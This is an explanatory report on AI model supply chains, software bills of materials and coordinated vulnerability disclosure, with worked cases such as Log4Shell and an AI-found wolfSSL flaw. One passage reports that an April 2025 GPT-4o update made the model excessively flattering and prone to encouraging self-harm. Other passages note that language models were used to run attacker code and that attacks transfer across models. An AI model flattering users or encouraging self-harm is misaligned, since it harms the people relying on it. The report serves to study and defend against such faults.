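# Bills of Materials and Vulnerability Disclosure for AI Model Supply Chains

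## How AI models are built from other models and data

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations, datasets and models used to build an AI product. Most companies that sell AI products adapt a model that someone else trained, often on text or images that a third party collected. Few train a model from scratch. When a product does something unsafe, the cause may lie several steps back in the supply chain, in the work of people the seller has never dealt with.

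Software companies have the same problem and use two practices to address it. A bill of materials lists the components inside a product. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, people report a security flaw privately to those who can fix it before the public learns of it. Companies, governments and researchers are now adapting both practices to AI. How well either can work depends on how models are derived from one another, which differs in some awkward ways from how programs are.

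### Weights and pre-training

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. A model may have a trillion weights. They are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who copies those files has, for practical purposes, copied the model.

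Developers set a model's weights by training it. The weights start at random values, the network processes examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error slightly smaller. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, a term that also covers any trained model that others adapt or build on.

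### Making one model from another

At those prices, almost everyone starts from an existing model. A model made from another is called a derivative model, and there are five common ways to make one.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images, and can change every weight. It typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to work cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Base-model developers also fine-tune their own models before release, so a chat assistant has usually been through both stages of training by the time outsiders can use it.

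An adapter adds a small set of new weights to a model without changing the original ones. LoRA, the best-known kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, while a 4,000 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 4,000 matrix A hold 64,000 in total. The adapter file is useless without its base model, so *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page for beginners, tells publishers to name the exact base model and revision. A publisher can also add BA to W once and release the result as a single full-sized model, whose files no longer separate the original weights from the adapter's changes.

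Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them, as in αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂. Averaging requires models of the same shape, so in practice the parent models often share an ancestor. Because a merged model has several parents, a model's lineage (the models and datasets it descends from) can form a web rather than a tree.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, shrinks a model of 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35. The rounding changes the weights slightly, so the compressed file doesn't match the original bit for bit, even though the two models behave similarly.

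Unlike the other methods, distillation passes on no weights. A developer collects the outputs of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned its DeepSeek-V3 model on reasoning produced by its R1 model, at a reported cost of about $10,000. Because training the student requires only the teacher's outputs, the teacher can be a model whose developer has never shared its weights.

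Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lets uploaders name a model's parent. Its *Model Cards* documentation lists four relationships between the two: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version. It has no label for distillation, which matters because a student model can learn a teacher model's behaviour without any file connecting them.

This reuse happens on a large scale. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models in a 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face. Of these, 1,145,805 were created in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022. A year before the snapshot, the total was about 1.86 million. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranged those models into family trees and found sprawling lines of fine-tunes, very uneven in size. *Founder effects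 shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million recorded parent-to-child links in data from about the same time.

Raw counts exaggerate how many models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the hub's complete download history and kept only models with at least 200 downloads, which left 851,000 out of 1.88 million. Three groups that mostly repackage and compress other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so a company that thinks it is using a well-known developer's model may well be running a volunteer's copy.

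### Who is in the chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation that receives the inputs is downstream. Six parties matter most for faults in models.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector (Common Crawl, Scale AI) | The original sources, and its own filtering and labelling | The next version of the dataset |
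| Base-model developer (Meta, OpenAI) | Its training runs, weights and test results, and the data as it arrived | The weights, through more training; for a model it hosts, the version that customers get |
| Fine-tuner (Meditron, Vicuna) | The data it adds; the parent's weights only if they are open | The new model's behaviour, including safety training the parent had |
| Model hub (Hugging Face) | The files, and what uploaders declare about them | Whether a listing stays up |
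| Application builder (a firm selling a legal assistant) | The prompts, filters and outputs of its own product | Those, and the choice of model |
| Deployer (a bank, a hospital) | The people who use the system, and what happens to them | Settings and logging, and whether the system runs at all |

The party nearest to the harm knows least about the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) makes the same point about users of AI services, who often can see little of the upstream processes, whether or not they pay. Upstream developers also have limited knowledge of downstream risks. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that a developer could predict or address the risks of every modification others make to its model.

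The industry is less orderly than the table suggests. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and a chatbot operator, and user data often flows back upstream to improve the models. For this reason, Cen and colleagues prefer the term "network". They mapped it from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, but private deals are missing from the map.

### Open weights and access through an API

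How a downstream party gets a model heavily affects what it can find out about it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and enough code to run them. Anyone can then download the model, give it any input, and see the full set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. They can also alter the model and share the altered copy.

With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one whose procedure for turning input into output is hidden. That procedure may include pre-processing, one or more language models, and post-processing. A customer who sees a bad answer cannot tell which of these produced it, and may not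 be able to reproduce it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of such services do not see version numbers, and that nobody outside the developer can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed.

Explaining a system's predictions is harder when the system is built on a chain of closed services. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a developer that cannot probe the upstream models as it could its own, so it must build its explanation from those its suppliers provide. These explanations can become less reliable as they accumulate.

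A provider may let customers fine-tune a closed model on the provider's machines. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider supplies the model and computing power, while the customer supplies data and expertise. Both therefore shape the model's behaviour, but the customer never holds the weights.

Open weights help anyone investigating a fault, but they do not reveal what went into the training. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

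### How a model differs from an ordinary program

A programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the instruction that causes it. But a model's behaviour is learned from training data, so its weights contain no line that reads "refuse this request". An unwanted behaviour may come from thousands of training examples, none of which looks alarming by itself.

Testing a model also differs from testing ordinary software. Ordinary software either has a given bug or does not, but everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one message is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed messages may only require an update to the training data. A repeatable method for getting past the filter is more serious. So the evidence for a fault in a model is normally a rate measured over many trials, except for the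 few outputs so bad that a single occurrence is unacceptable.

A software company can fix a flaw by changing the faulty code and shipping a patch, but a model's developer may have to retrain the model, alter its architecture or narrow its intended use. None of these is guaranteed to remove the unwanted behaviour without affecting others. Filters around the model can block some bad outputs, but any user can switch them off if the model's weights are open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) adds that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially modify once a model has absorbed it.

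### Vulnerabilities, flaws and incidents

Security engineers use "vulnerability" narrowly to mean a weakness that lets someone violate a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading secret data, changing data without authorisation or making the service unavailable. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier. In AI, for example, CVE-2023-29374 identifies a weakness that let an attacker use a language model to run code on someone else's computer.

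Many problems with AI models involve no attacker. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. This was a flaw, meaning a property of an AI system that makes undesirable or unsafe behaviour possible, whether or not it is also a vulnerability. The definition is still changing. Cattell and colleagues first defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the model, which covers little when the developer has stated neither. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, includes anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This second definition is more usable, though it doesn't specify whose implicit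 policy counts.

An incident is an event, and a single flaw can cause many incidents or none so far. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as a case where an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to actual harm to people, their rights, infrastructure, property or the environment. It calls potential harm a hazard. Other definitions include near misses, which suits a warning system better because people can learn the same lesson from a near miss with less harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing recurrences and identifying new risks among the uses of incident reports.

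Fake pornographic images of real people are a clear example of an incident. Channel 4 reported in March 2024 that hundreds of British celebrities had been victims of them. Williams and colleagues, who cite the report, wanted to know whether modified versions of public image models had produced such images. They found this plausible for at least some of the images but could not confirm it for any.

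### Tracing and warning

Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The hospital bought the product from an application builder, which runs a quantised model that a volunteer uploaded. That model was made from a research group's fine-tune of a large company's base model, which was trained partly on a web crawl. Someone has to trace the fault upstream to the step that introduced it, then warn everyone else downstream of that step whose product contains it. Records and reporting channels for AI are worth having to the extent that they help with tracing or warning.

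The jobs depend on each other. If the hospital only rewrites its prompt, every other product built on that fine-tune stays just as dangerous. If investigators blame the base model when the fine-tuning data caused the problem, thousands of firms receive a warning that does not apply to them.

Tracing a model's origins is easier than warning its users in one respect: a fine-tuner normally knows which model it started from, so the information exists even if nobody wrote it down. When GPT-4o went wrong, OpenAI returned to the earlier version, which fixed the problem for everyone who used the model through OpenAI. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hub can remove a listing, but existing copies keep working, and the developer has no list of who holds them or what they have since built.

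A model's lineage does not identify every developer affected by a flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that failures may transfer between models and systems, and some attacks work on many models at once. Longpre and colleagues found in their FLARE-AI survey of twelve reporting systems that the recipient of a report does not share it with other groups by default, so whoever discovers such a flaw has to write to each affected developer separately.

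## Software bills of materials and where they fell short

Software developers faced the tracing problem years before AI developers did. A programmer who needs to draw a chart or read a date usually installs somebody else's library, which brings in other libraries. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, found that popular JavaScript projects contained an average of 1,143 such components, only about a tenth of which the programmers had chosen directly. The libraries a product uses directly are its top-level dependencies, and everything those libraries bring in is a transitive dependency. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of all these components and how they depend on each other.

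### How SBOMs became a standard

In 2018 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) began bringing together software makers, their customers and security researchers to work out what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. In May 2021, after hackers had inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network software, Executive Order 14028 brought SBOMs into federal software purchasing. Two months later NTIA published its minimum elements, which are seven pieces of information: each component's supplier, name, version, another unique identifier and dependency relationships, plus the SBOM's author and time of creation. NTIA asked only for top-level dependencies because the tools available then could handle little more.

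The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later took over the work. In July 2026, it and its partners replaced NTIA's list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new list has ten more fields, including a signature, the component's licence and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It also changes "supplier" to "producer", because people had been unsure whether a supplier was the maker or the distributor. SBOM authors must now distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding.

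The biggest change is that an SBOM should now list every component, however deeply nested. This is so that readers who don't find a library in it can conclude that a new vulnerability in that library doesn't affect them. The standard is demanding because a single omission gives false reassurance.

In September 2025, 18 agencies from 15 countries, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, signed CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025). The document does not commit the signatories to any policy, but they warn that differing technical versions of SBOMs could hinder adoption.

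Most software bills of materials use one of two file formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX began at the Linux Foundation as a way to track software licences and is now an ISO standard. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. An SPDX file typically holds a list of packages and a separate list of relationships between them, while a CycloneDX file lists components and, for each one, the components it depends on. Both have since gained fields for AI models and datasets. The choice of format matters little when a tool can write either, but converting an existing file is harder. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) had to drop one of its tests because one tool wrote SPDX and another could read only CycloneDX.

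### Log4Shell, step by step

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021, a vulnerability in it called Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) became public. Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could make a program download and run malicious code just by getting such text into a log, for instance by typing it into a login form.

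Suppose a hospital's appointment system uses a reporting library, the library uses a database connector, and the connector uses Log4j 2.14.1. Nobody at the hospital, and perhaps nobody at the vendor, has heard of Log4j.

The vendor's SBOM has an entry for each library and a link for each dependency. The Log4j entry includes a package URL, or purl, which gives the packaging system, maker, name and version on one line: `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`. When the Log4Shell advisory comes out, a scanner compares its package name and range of vulnerable versions with every purl in the hospital's SBOMs. The name matches and 2.14.1 is within the range, so the scanner raises an alert. By following the links back up, the hospital learns that the appointment system is the product at risk, and the vendor learns which of its libraries brought Log4j in.

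The alert shows that the vulnerable version is present, but not that an attacker can exploit it. The vendor may, for example, have deleted the part of Log4j that does the fetching, which was a common emergency measure. It can tell its customers this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which names a product, a vulnerability and a status. Here the status would be "not affected", and the stated reason would be that the vulnerable code is absent. The other statuses are "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation".

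According to CISA and its co-signatories, Log4j was usually a transitive dependency, and organisations without SBOMs often had to search for it by hand during the incident. Those with SBOMs reported a fairly straightforward response. These are the organisations' own accounts, passed on by agencies that promote SBOMs, but searching a list is plausibly quicker than searching every machine.

### Incomplete lists

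The hospital's search works only if Log4j is in the list. Software generates most SBOMs, and different generators produce different results. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a test by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools examined the same application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies.

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They ran three free generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with each project's lock files, where the package installer records the exact version of every package it installs. The table gives the average share of those packages that each generator listed.

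| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

Most of the disagreement came from design choices. Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies, such as testing tools, which programmers use but don't ship. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the product needs to run and none of the 4,930 used only in development. But it listed both kinds in projects that used a different package installer. A customer such as the hospital runs only the shipped code, so it is in less danger than the low JavaScript scores suggest. The scores matter more to the vendor, because attackers have also targeted development tools. Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX precisely defines which dependencies belong in an SBOM, so Prado and colleagues argue that the standards need to change as well as the tools.

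The results were much worse without lock files. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, and cdxgen found 3.2% of the Rust packages. Someone who searched an empty SBOM for Log4j would wrongly conclude they were safe.

Transitive dependencies are especially easy to omit from an SBOM. Bhuiyan and colleagues studied the SBOMs that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects. If a dependency has no version number, GitHub's tool omits all of that dependency's own dependencies. Only 41.4% of the SBOMs for Java projects gave a version for every top-level dependency. In the hospital's case, a missing version number for the reporting library would be enough to leave Log4j out of the SBOM.

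For 600 of the projects, Bhuiyan and colleagues also worked out each project's true list of dependencies. For Java projects, GitHub's tool found 38.2% of the components, while Microsoft's found 98.4%. For Python projects, even Microsoft's tool, the best of the four they tested, found only 66.4%, and more than half of the components it listed were wrong.

In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) blame faulty SBOMs on the input rather than the tools. When they gave Syft and Trivy lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, the two tools produced identical lists, covering more than 270,000 dependencies without an error. But the researchers checked the output against the same lock files, so the test shows only that the tools can copy a complete list where one exists. Of the 2,414 projects in the study, 1,673 had no lock file. The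 researchers' scripts could create one for 96.4% of the Rust projects without one, but only 19.1% of the Python ones. The researchers also left out JavaScript, because both tools returned empty SBOMs from its most common lock file. Keeping lock files is still good advice, and it takes little effort.

Some software never passes through a package installer. *Software Dark Matter* cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, which bundle an application with everything it needs to run. The study found that 51% of the images contained at least one package installed by hand, and that prominent SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

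CISA is more optimistic. It dropped NTIA's request that recipients tolerate mistakes because it says they can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. The studies by Bhuiyan and Prado, from the summer and autumn of 2026, make that hard to accept. CISA's minimum elements also don't include checks of accuracy and completeness, a gap that TechInformed pointed out in *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. CISA does suggest that recipients look for unlisted components with tools that analyse the finished program.

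### Identifiers that do not match

A vulnerability scanner can miss a component even when the bill of materials lists it. In Bhuiyan and colleagues' tests, Trivy gave a purl for only 17.7% of the components it listed in C projects, and a scanner that searches by purl cannot look up the rest. Prado and colleagues found a purl on every component in JavaScript and Rust, but they used CycloneDX output, while Bhuiyan and colleagues used SPDX. The problem therefore varies with the language and perhaps the format.

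A purl without a version can match vulnerabilities that don't affect the version in use. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a common Python package, the vulnerability database returned two vulnerabilities. Without the version it returned six, and a user would have to work out which applied.

Tools may also identify the same component differently. One project that Prado and colleagues examined installs a package called `@hot-loader/react-dom` under the alias `react-dom`, the name of a different, much better-known package. Syft reported the real name, while cdxgen and Trivy reported the alias, so a search based on their SBOMs would return advisories for the wrong package. For another component, one tool gave a version number, the second a commit hash and the third a URL.

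The supplier's name would help tell such packages apart, but none of the three generators in Prado and colleagues' study filled it in. GitHub's tool also leaves it out, which was enough to keep all 10,000 of its SBOMs from meeting NTIA's 2021 minimum.

### False alarms

Vulnerability scanners produce many alerts that don't matter, even when the SBOM is accurate. Zhou and colleagues took accurate SBOMs for 16 projects, ran two scanners on them and checked every reported vulnerability against the source code by hand. Nine of the 113 reports were real. Twelve of the projects had no real vulnerabilities.

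Most of the false alarms occurred because the project never used the vulnerable part of the library. One Ruby project drew ten alerts for a large library called activesupport. Nearly all of them concerned attacks over the web, but the project used only a small, unrelated part of the library. Sixteen projects are too few to make 92% a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, and a hand check can miss an unusual attack. But the cause was the same in all four programming languages, and it follows from how the scanners work. They compare names and versions and don't analyze what the program does.

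Checking whether a program ever calls the vulnerable function cut the 113 reports to 42 and kept all nine real ones. Zhou and colleagues automated the check for 12 projects in the Go language, where it cut 121 reports to 31. They could do this because Go's vulnerability database records which functions are affected. Most advisories for other languages mention the functions only in ordinary prose, if at all.

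VEX statements are supposed to spare customers this work, but Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format for communicating a result. Someone at the vendor still has to do the analysis. Churakova and colleagues tested seven tools that generate VEX reports, using 48 container images. The number of vulnerabilities found ranged from 191 to 18,680. The two most similar tools, Trivy and Grype, shared 69% of their combined findings, and no group of five tools agreed on more than 3.4%. Agreement depended most on which vulnerability databases the tools consulted, and those databases are themselves under strain. The tools look up components much as a scanner does, so customers should not treat their output as a vendor's considered judgement that a product is safe.

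### SBOMs that nobody reads

A 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations found that 76% were working on SBOM adoption, according to *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025). However, when *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023) surveyed 22 people from critical open-source projects, nine were unfamiliar with SBOMs and another seven knew of them but had not adopted them.

*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that producing and delivering SBOMs were among the security tasks that software organisations adopted least. Its interviews indicated that the use of SBOMs received from others was "not yet happening", and that some organisations may regard SBOMs as a compliance checkbox.

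*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) disputes this picture, arguing that developers use SBOMs extensively and successfully but end users don't know about it. Its evidence, conversations at meetings and conferences, is thin, but the survey in *BOMs Away!* offers some support. Of 61 people who worked with SBOMs, 55 named managing dependencies as a main use, and 22 named security.

The value of an SBOM lies in what people do with its data. A consultant interviewed for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) made a similar point: "The SBOM itself isn't the valuable part." A developer can benefit from an SBOM of its own product even if no customer ever opens it. But that does little for a hospital, which needs to search the SBOMs of everything it runs, from many vendors, on the day an advisory comes out.

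### What the law requires now

The US federal government has retreated from its software security requirements for vendors. Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to collect a form from each software vendor attesting that it followed certain secure development practices, and allowed agencies to demand an SBOM as well. The Biden administration directed that the form be written into federal procurement rules, but the Trump administration withdrew that directive, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

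On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded both memoranda, calling their requirements "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a software inventory. They may also use the form or write SBOMs into their contracts, but no government-wide rule requires either. The industry was not united behind the change. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, the industry group he directs, had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Its main complaint was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices.

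The European Union is moving the other way. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, when the Act applies in full, manufacturers will have to include an SBOM in each product's technical documentation. This requirement is weaker than CISA's guidance because the SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, so the hospital's copy of Log4j, three levels down, could be left out. Manufacturers must show the documentation to regulators on request, but they can decide whether customers see the SBOM.

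Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The legal test for active exploitation is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). The duty does not cover a vulnerability that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited.

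ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available for a vulnerability, and within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident. The same duties apply to organisations that look after open-source software, to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

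Manufacturers file each report once, through a shared online platform that was live by mid-September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The report goes to ENISA and to the manufacturer's national incident response team, which passes it on to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, though it may delay this in exceptional circumstances. The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities in any part of the product, including libraries the manufacturer did not write. But the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, and a manufacturer that doesn't know its product contains Log4j may hear of attacks on Log4j without realising it has anything to report.

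## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and where it fell short

A hospital can use an SBOM to learn that it runs Log4j, but that helps little until someone finds the flaw in Log4j, gets its developers to fix it and announces it. The usual process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder first reports the flaw privately and it is made public after an agreed time.

### Secrecy and full disclosure

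In November 1988, a self-copying program written by graduate student Robert Morris spread through the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Administrators had no central place to share what they were learning about it. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The center has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities ever since.

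In its early years, CERT/CC kept reports confidential until the supplier had a fix. Critics complained that this gave suppliers little reason to hurry. In 1993, some critics began publishing full details of vulnerabilities on the Bugtraq mailing list, often with attack code. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users can't protect themselves against a flaw they haven't heard of, and that embarrassment pushes suppliers to act. Suppliers replied that publication also informs attackers who didn't know about the flaw, before customers have a fix to install.

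CVD is a compromise between the two camps that keeps vulnerabilities secret for a limited time. In 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' products, chose 90 days in 2014, and many others copied it. Two international standards now cover the supplier's role: ISO/IEC 29147 describes how suppliers deal with outsiders, from receiving reports to publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 describes how they investigate and fix vulnerabilities in between.

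Finders also need a reason to report. Netscape began paying for reports of bugs in its web browser in 1995, and many companies now run such "bug bounties".

Testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws. In 2008, Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in its fare cards at a conference. Because of this legal risk, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advises suppliers to offer "safe harbour". This is a promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

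That promise binds only the supplier who makes it. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline charges against good-faith researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that any administration can revise this policy and that it does not stop civil lawsuits or state prosecutions.

### One vulnerability from report to advisory

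wolfSSL is an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. In 2026, Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A fake bank site would have looked perfectly genuine. CISA's guidance sets out how a supplier should handle a report like this, and Anthropic has its own policy for the finder's side.

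The finder first looks for the supplier's disclosure policy, which a file called security.txt on the supplier's website should point to. A good report includes a proof of concept, meaning a small program or input that triggers the flaw. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it. The company also labels the report as coming from AI and attaches a proposed fix if it has one.

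The supplier should acknowledge the report within two or three business days. It then triages the report by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. Most suppliers rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10 on factors such as whether the attacker needs a password and what they can do once inside. The score doesn't reflect how much a particular customer depends on the product. Anthropic's public list of findings rates the wolfSSL flaw critical, the highest category.

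Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. This period is called the embargo. Suppliers and finders can negotiate its length, but CISA warns that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, because someone else may find the same flaw. This happened in 2014 with Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, another encryption library. Two teams found it independently within weeks of each other. OpenSSL's developers released the fix the day the second report arrived, two days earlier than planned.

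During the embargo the supplier writes a fix and ideally lets the finder check it. CISA also asks suppliers to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in their code and not to fix flaws silently. Customers are much less likely to install an update if nobody tells them it fixes a security flaw.

The vulnerability also needs a name. Before 1999, each security company used its own names, so customers couldn't easily tell whether two warnings concerned the same flaw. That year MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started the CVE list with 321 entries. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) now assign the identifiers. There were 502 CNAs by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. The wolfSSL flaw's identifier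 is CVE-2026-5194.

Finally, the supplier publishes an advisory with the severity, the affected versions and what customers should do. CISA recommends a machine-readable format, so that software can compare the advisory with a customer's SBOMs. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after the patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. That delay may protect them less than it used to. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found hackers getting better at using AI to work out from patches how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them.

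### When many products contain the same flaw

Suppose a company makes a network module whose software includes wolfSSL. A second company builds the module into an infusion pump, and a hospital buys the pump. The hospital cannot install wolfSSL's patch itself. The module maker has to produce new software, and the pump maker has to test and distribute it. If wolfSSL's developers disclose the vulnerability before both companies are ready, attackers learn of it while the hospital still has no way to fix it.

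So the downstream suppliers need to hear about the flaw during the embargo. A finder can rarely contact them all and may hand the job to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC. Since 2020, CERT/CC has run its cases on VINCE, a web platform where finders, suppliers and coordinators can talk privately. CISA also uses VINCE, and the national laboratory INL supports CISA in this work. INL's presentation *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how analysts check that a report is new, open a case and put the finder in touch with the supplier. If the supplier doesn't respond, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows CISA to publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the supplier, even without a patch.

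The coordinator's hardest task is working out whom to contact. A library's developers may know their paying customers, but anyone can download open-source code without telling them. The coordinator could write to every company that might use wolfSSL, but CISA warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. If it writes to too few, the suppliers it missed will learn of the vulnerability at the same time as attackers.

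Complete SBOMs would make this much easier, because a search for wolfSSL would find the affected products. But suppliers mostly keep their SBOMs private, so the coordinator has to ask each one whether it is affected, and the accuracy of the answer depends on how complete the supplier's own SBOM is. EU law will require SBOMs to cover only top-level dependencies. A pump maker that listed no more than those would see the network module in its SBOM but not wolfSSL, and might tell the coordinator in good faith that its pumps were unaffected.

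Suppliers say this matching is already difficult. At an online forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, which sells products built from open-source software, said inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect an upstream vulnerability to the products it affects. She recommended putting purls for the upstream source into SBOMs. Daniel Larson of CISA said AI tools are finding vulnerabilities in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who is responsible for even assigning an identifier.

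### The CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database

The CVE system for naming vulnerabilities still depends on one sponsor, CISA. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment. A year later, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, said the programme's funding was secure and had "never been an issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is hard to reconcile with the events of 2025.

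The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already cut back its analysis of CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A record may contain little more than a description, so NIST's analysts used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every one. Many scanners rely on those lists. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to analyse every record because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

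According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026), NIST now prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software classed as critical under Executive Order 14028. Other vulnerabilities still appear in the database, but NIST adds details to them only if someone asks and it has time. NIST also shelved most of its backlog from before March 2026.

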